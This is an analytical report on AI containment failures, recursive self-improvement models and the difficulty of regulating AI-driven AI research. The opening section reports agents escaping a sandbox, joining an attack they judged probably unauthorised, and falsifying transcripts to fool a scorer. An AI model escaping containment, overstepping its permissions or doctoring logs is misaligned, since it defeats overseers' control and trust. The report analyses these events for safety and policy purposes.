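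Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are so many agents. If 1,000 of 50,000 agents would break out without the extra protection, ten still would with it. Agents can also share what they find. In July, one agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours.

Other facts count against a purely operational explanation. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. After agents compromised the installation service in June and early July, the company took it offline, restricted and rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Ordinary engineering fixed the flaws that staff knew about, but by 8 July agents had found others and were back on the internet. This is the best evidence in either case that the agents' capability, and not just carelessness, was the problem.

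OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway. Better-aligned models would be less likely to try to cross a boundary, but operators need boundaries mainly when they are unsure that a model is aligned.

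The two cases are good evidence against relying on complicated, connected software to contain thousands of persistent agents, but weak evidence against stricter isolation, which neither company was using. OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant to make them more useful. Removing it was simple, but it also took away something the researchers had wanted. Developers may well be able to contain systems like these through engineering, but they will have to give up some usefulness to do it, and perhaps more as the systems improve.

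### How often the bounds held

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the most useful figure, which is how many times a model tried to cross a properly configured boundary and failed. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that rate does not measure the strength of the boundary, because the total includes runs in which the model did its task and never looked for a way out. OpenAI's figure of 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands has the same problem. The agents also did not act independently. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, so one early failure led to hundreds of others.

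Even if 300 independent attempts to break out all fail, the true escape rate could be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A company that faced 30,000 such attempts would then have to be ready for as many as 300 escapes. The calculation does not hold if agents can share discoveries, because their attempts are no longer independent, and the real risk could be considerably higher.

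A better test would pit a series of increasingly capable models against one carefully checked boundary. It would include some impossible tasks and long time limits, since those conditions did so much to drive the July attack. Testers would run each model with and without its normal safeguards, then repair every flaw they found before testing the next model. If escapes fell almost to zero and stayed there over several generations of models, that would support the engineering explanation. The pessimists would have the better case if each new generation kept finding flaws as fast as people could repair the old ones. Testers would also measure how long operators took to notice an escape, because a breach stopped within minutes may do no harm.

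Outsiders would need much more access than they have had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The July investigators had over a thousand transcripts, but their investigation concentrated on a single week and its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned repairs.

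Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The changes were all small and, as far as the researchers could tell, meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI maintained in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Until someone establishes whether they do, any count of how often the bounds held depends partly on logs that the agents may have been able to change.

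## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up

Developers can fix flaws in containment between model generations, but they will have less time to do so if each generation arrives sooner than the last. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people building their successors. Several papers from 2026 examine whether this help could make AI progress keep speeding up.

### The loop and its condition

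*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If better methods let a developer train an equally good model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

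The main loop has three steps.

1. Higher algorithmic efficiency gives a developer a more capable model for the same training compute.
2. A more capable model speeds up the search for new algorithmic improvements.
3. Those improvements raise efficiency again.

Past improvements also directly affect how hard it is to find new ones. They can make it harder, because the easy ideas have already been found, or easier, because researchers have better methods to build on.

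The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Let *d* be the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *c* the effect of efficiency on capability, and *r* the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements. Progress accelerates if

*d* + (*r* × *c*) > 1

In words, the direct elasticity plus the product of the two elasticities around the loop must exceed 1. The two elasticities around the loop multiply because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by *c* per cent, which raises the rate of new improvements by *r* × *c* per cent. The threshold is 1 because, once efficiency is 1 per cent higher, improvements must arrive 1 per cent faster to keep the percentage growth rate steady.

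Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration because it needs no growth in human labour or compute. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct elasticity has been well below 1, so firms have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find it to be below 1, which means that acceleration depends on the loop through capability.

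In an invented example, *d* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 1. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so progress slows. If *r* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The growth rate is proportional to efficiency raised to the power (total − 1). After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a total of 0.9 cuts the growth rate to about 79 per cent of its starting value, while a total of 1.1 raises it to about 126 per cent. The table assumes that efficiency starts out tripling each year.

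| Total elasticity | Years for the first tenfold gain | Second | Third | Growth rate after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | Half the starting rate |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Twice the starting rate |

For about the first two years, the three cases would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. In the bottom row, each tenfold gain takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many would occur within about nine years.

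### What the first calibration found

Nobody has measured *r*, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large the effect of capability on research would have to be for AI progress to speed itself up. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (staff and experimental compute) had both been roughly tripling each year. On those figures, a 1 per cent increase in research inputs eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency.

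They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They compared models' scores with their training compute and inferred that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Acceleration would then require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

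The actual figure since coding agents appeared seems to be about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time, and took the figure of a fourfold productivity gain from a later survey of Anthropic's staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

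This estimate is very rough. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The fourfold gain is self-reported and, according to the paper, very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over 16 points. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate.

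The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising, so the latest point probably had a larger effect than the average one. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the next few models.

### A doubling at Anthropic

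METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic's models were likely improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but were much less sure of the cause than of the acceleration itself.

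80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration. METR thought hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before a planned stock-market flotation. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, relays another objection, that Anthropic's progress seems to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR's answer may be incomplete, because the statement quoted in the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* (Știrile ProTV) covers only the compute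 used in training. Anthropic could also have bought more compute for experiments or for running AI researchers.

Even if AI did cause most of the doubling, this would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a much better tool can double the rate of progress once without raising it further. A rate that kept rising with each new model, after accounting for growth in staff and compute, would be evidence of a compounding loop.

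The doubling suggests that AI's contribution to research is already large. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research work, because AI assistance does not directly add chips or data and researchers use up the easiest ideas first. If so, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported may be less exaggerated than Cunningham and colleagues thought.

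### What could hold the loop back

The elasticities can fall as AI improves. Speeding up one part of research achieves little if another input runs short and nothing can replace it.

Human judgement is one such input. AI agents may write code well but be poor at deciding which questions are worth pursuing. If, for illustration, people still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most ten times faster. The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. According to Știrile ProTV, METR concluded in its November assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

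Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. By one estimate, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. A vast number of AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using data on four companies from 2014 to 2024. Its estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Whitfill and Wu both later contributed to Cunningham's paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

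How much AI can speed up its own improvement depends heavily on whether small experiments still show what works in larger models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether experiments have to grow that way.

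Inference compute limits how many AI researchers a developer can run and how long each can work on a problem. In July 2026 Cunningham and others at METR measured how much agents with different budgets could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general. AI could ease the compute limit by finding cheaper ways to run models, which would let the same chips support more AI researchers.

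A shortage of training compute matters most if new methods help only in large models. One study found that pre-training methods had improved efficiency by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large models because their growing budgets led them to look for such methods. With a fixed budget, developers could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do.

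Better data may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Filtering web text seems to give a one-time gain, but AI could help design new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Such tasks work best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. AI might therefore improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but more slowly at work that is harder to check. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate would still hold, because it depends only on the skills that AI research uses.

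When AI helps with some parts of AI development much more than others, progress can also speed up briefly and then slow down. Suppose that two stages of training cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and nearly all further savings must come from the other stage. Some methods also have a built-in limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

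Money can relieve some of these shortages, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. This route is slower and can meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November assessment found no convincing evidence of a major obstacle in the next year.

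### More workers or better workers

Many growth models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones, which implies that enough first-year students could replace a leading scientist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) drops this assumption. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, which is the compute used to run models rather than train them.

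Acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each must have a "return" above 1, meaning that it doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. The return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. The paper says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws, so it is more likely than capability to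 be the bottleneck. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on the bold assumption that a research task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. The estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, AI would take over more than 90 per cent of the remaining human work in a year. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make major autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. If the true return on capability is much lower, efficiency may not be the tighter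 limit. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute.

Tadepalli's near-even result is consistent with the earlier calibration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly capability was feeding back into research in 2025 and 2026, while Tadepalli's condition describes where the process would eventually lead if recent trends continued. The feedback can be too weak to cause acceleration now and still lead to it later.

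### How long each round takes

Equations like these usually assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a model before it can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether capability could approach infinity by a fixed date.

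If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds. For example, a score that starts at 2 and is squared every year would rise to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It would grow far faster than exponentially but still be finite every year.

Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite, and the gains add up without limit. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all finish within four years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit.

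Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new chip-making technology can take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. In the invented example with a total elasticity of 1.1, any minimum generation time removes the nine-year limit.

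A measured elasticity above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but can't prove one, and a measured elasticity below 1 can't rule one out, because the outcome depends on every later stage. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in its equations. Its model uses a reproduction number, like those used for epidemics. This number is the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

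The length of the cycle caps the speed of this growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six-month cycles, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many staff or chips the developer adds. In the basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone does not show that the number is above 1. When the number has just passed 1, the result may look like ordinary progress at first, and the number can fall back below 1 as research gets harder.

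Laboratories can also pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Together they reach 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would miss the combined effect.

In Burtsev's simulations, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than half a year with the strongest feedback. These figures are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths, so Burtsev chose values that illustrate different kinds of behaviour.

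### Automation, acceleration and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, fully automated research, or runaway growth. Full automation does not imply self-sustaining acceleration, and self-sustaining acceleration does not imply an explosion.

Even if AI took over all AI research, progress could slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved. Good's 1965 argument leaves out this possibility. Progress can also accelerate without full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely as the human share shrinks.

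Acceleration also need not become an explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define strictly as capability reaching infinity in finite time. If capability's monthly growth rate rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept climbing at that pace, growth would be accelerating, but capability would never reach infinity. On some scales, even an infinite value can mean little. If a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, for example, it has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Similarly, a system could have an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

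Faster AI research would be dangerous even without an explosion or continued acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. A developer that now has a year between generations to test its containment would have about five weeks.

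## Why self-improvement is hard to forbid

A government that thought five weeks too short could try to forbid using AI to improve AI. It would have to decide which activities to forbid, because developers can improve a system in several ways, some of which involve no training.

### What a ban would have to cover

| Way to improve a system | Example | Could limits on large-scale compute stop it? |
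|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | A developer trains a larger successor from scratch | Yes, if the model needs a very large run |
| Train a finished model further | A developer rewards a model for solving harder programming tasks | Only when the extra training is itself very large |
| Improve the tools and instructions around fixed weights | An engineer gives an agent a memory, or splits a job among several agents | No |
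| Use more inference compute | The model works longer on each problem, or more copies work at once | Only for very large numbers of copies |
| Improve chips and code | A designer makes a faster processor, or a programmer makes training software waste less time | Limits can hold back the supply of new chips, but not better code |

Large training runs are the easiest to control, because they need so many specialised chips. A regulator could keep a register of big data centres and cap the computation used to train any one model. But a fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that each laboratory gets about four times as much out of the same compute every year. At that rate, a developer could match a forbidden model two years later with a sixteenth of the compute. The regulator would have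 to keep lowering the cap, which would then apply to smaller and smaller companies.

A cap on pre-training would also miss some of the main sources of recent progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. This faster progress coincided with greater use of inference compute and of reinforcement learning after pre-training. A regulator could limit inference compute too, since a laboratory needs a data centre to run a hundred thousand agents. But outsiders can't tell from how busy the chips are whether the agents are answering customers or designing the next model.

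Small experiments would escape a cap altogether, because they use too little compute for a regulator of data centres to notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far each attempt closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

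However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A cap on large runs might therefore let agents discover methods while preventing developers from learning which ones work at scale. If the cap were temporary, developers could save up the untested methods, and the first model trained after the cap ended might be a larger improvement than usual.

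### Research that looks like ordinary programming

Most AI research is making complicated programs run better, designing and running experiments, and building the software for both. Hyperdimensional argues that much of this work is software engineering, and that lab executives have for years called the distinction between research and engineering false. OpenAI gives researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of the Technical Staff".

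In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. A bank whose payroll software kept crashing might ask for the same help, but these programs were training AI models, so fixing them sooner also meant better models sooner.

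Anthropic also gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training would not speed up by as much. Customers in every industry pay for this same ability to optimise code, and a developer could hardly remove it without making the model a worse programmer.

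Lawmakers could not solve the problem by banning "recursive self-improvement" by name, because the term has no settled meaning. A ban using the broadest definition would apply to a laboratory engineer who accepts a line of code suggested by an AI. Anthropic's definition requires a system to develop its own successor with full autonomy. Nobody has built such a system, so a ban using that definition would not affect current practice.

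*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. It warns that broader rules would treat all use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, even though this is a long-standing practice in the field. The essay's proposal is probably the most workable one available, but an inspector would have to judge what counts as practical oversight. At Anthropic, people already struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs. If a rule required a human to approve every change, a company could comply by having a few engineers approve thousands of changes they had barely read.

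### How much of their own research laboratories automate

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines added to its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is based on lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

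A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, included a simple example that helps explain the eightfold rise. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even if coding became instant, they could only produce twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code is for jobs nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives examples of such jobs, including long-postponed repairs, so the extra code is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

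Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to what a regulator would want to know, because it rates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. That extrapolation is based on only six months of data.

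OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurement, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. The personal blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

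The evidence on Claude's judgement is more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A Claude model judged both tests.

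### Doubts about the figures

Companies that sell AI models have a reason to make them look productive, and their employees may overestimate how much the models help. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. By October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them in quick, informal polls and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

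METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic depends on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other laboratories' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

A figure this uncertain would make a poor legal trigger, as Anthropic has found with its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be higher.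 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic and an evaluator with access to its private data could not settle whether it had crossed a threshold, a court would struggle to do so.

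Other evidence suggests that AI is much weaker at real research than at benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that their models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Naam had little data from Anthropic because the company had not published the same detail. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

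These two papers' findings count against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but two papers are too few to settle much. Agents that fail at whole projects can still save researchers a lot of time on short tasks. The findings also don't make a ban easier to write, because the short programming tasks that AI does well are the hardest to separate from ordinary software work.

### Why a pause needs verification

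A laboratory that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would change who leads but do little else. If the most careful developers slow down and the least careful do not, the least careful catch up. Companies also face financial pressure to continue. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November flotation.

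Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each laboratory work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for any one company, but if every laboratory considers its rivals less cautious, none will slow down. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

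Verification could change this calculation, because each laboratory could pause if it knew that the others had paused too. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in more than one country would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Treaties on nuclear missiles have achieved something similar, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build.

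Anthropic writes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, because their inputs have many other uses. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. Even if they confirmed that nobody was training a large model, engineers could still be using an existing one to write better training code for later. A pause on large runs is therefore much easier to verify than a pause on self-improvement as a whole.

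Inspectors who work inside the companies could see more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October. But inspectors may find it hard to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is heavily redacted, and it reports that Anthropic's reason was to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. His concern is plausible, although secrecy also benefits the company commercially. Rivals who cannot see the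 evidence would have to trust the inspectors.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused more training in September, after another agent got around its network controls, and shelved a model planned for release in October. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, called for outside evaluators inside each company, joint control of AI's pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang rejected it.

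Support for slowing AI development often falls well short of a promise to stop it. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for government backing of an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a jurisdiction, which could mean a delay of any length. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first.

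The slowdowns so far have been short, and research continued despite them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October, around the time of Amodei's first essay or later. On 17 November, according to therandomarchivist, OpenAI published safety documentation for a new model that it rated "High" for self-improvement. The slowdowns are good evidence that a company can stop a particular training run to fix a specific safety problem, but much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for long while a rival pulled ahead.

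Anthropic's latest delay is longer. It has put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Punto Informatico reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would restrict what developers do with each new model, so lawmakers would not have to define AI research in general. According to the passage quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a regulator could extend that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

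A required wait before a new model could influence its successor would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. With a 60-day wait, a developer could complete at most about six rounds a year, however capable its models became. Evaluators would have that time to look for dangerous behaviour. But each round could still bring a large improvement, and the developer could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

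Enforcement would raise some of the same problems with definitions. Someone would have to decide when a model is substantially more capable than the last, and whether an engineer who uses it to fix shared software is improving future models. A company could avoid the second question by keeping the new model away from all its technical staff, which would be simple to check but expensive. Inspectors with access to the company's records could at least see who had used the model and for what.

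Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts do not expect the proposal to stop the most dangerous advances. It also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI outright. If a ban applied to a level of capability, regulators would not need to determine how a developer reached it, but they would need to predict a model's capability before training or act after the model exists.

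Neither measure is close to becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation on AI has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Trump could still veto a bill. Even if he signed one, inspectors could enforce a waiting period only at companies they can identify and enter, not against someone improving a downloaded model on private hardware.

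## Whether individuals could run a self-improving system

A person improving a downloaded model at home doesn't have to pass inspections but does have to pay for computers. How far they could get depends on the kind of improvement they attempt. The rental costs in this section assume $3 an hour for one data-centre graphics card, a round figure for illustration.

| What the person does | Hardware | Cost | Likely gain |
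|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a hosted model to improve code | A laptop | A subscription or usage fees | Better code, but the same model |
| Runs an agent that rewrites its own tools while the weights stay fixed | A laptop and a hosted model, or enough cards to run an open-weight one | About $22,000 in one well-documented run | Large at first on the chosen test, until the model itself becomes the limit |
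| Fine-tunes an open-weight model | One card for a small model, 20 or more for the largest | About $70 a day for one card, $1,500 a day for 21 | Better performance on the kinds of task in the training |
| Trains a frontier successor | Tens of thousands of cards for weeks or months | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A more capable model |

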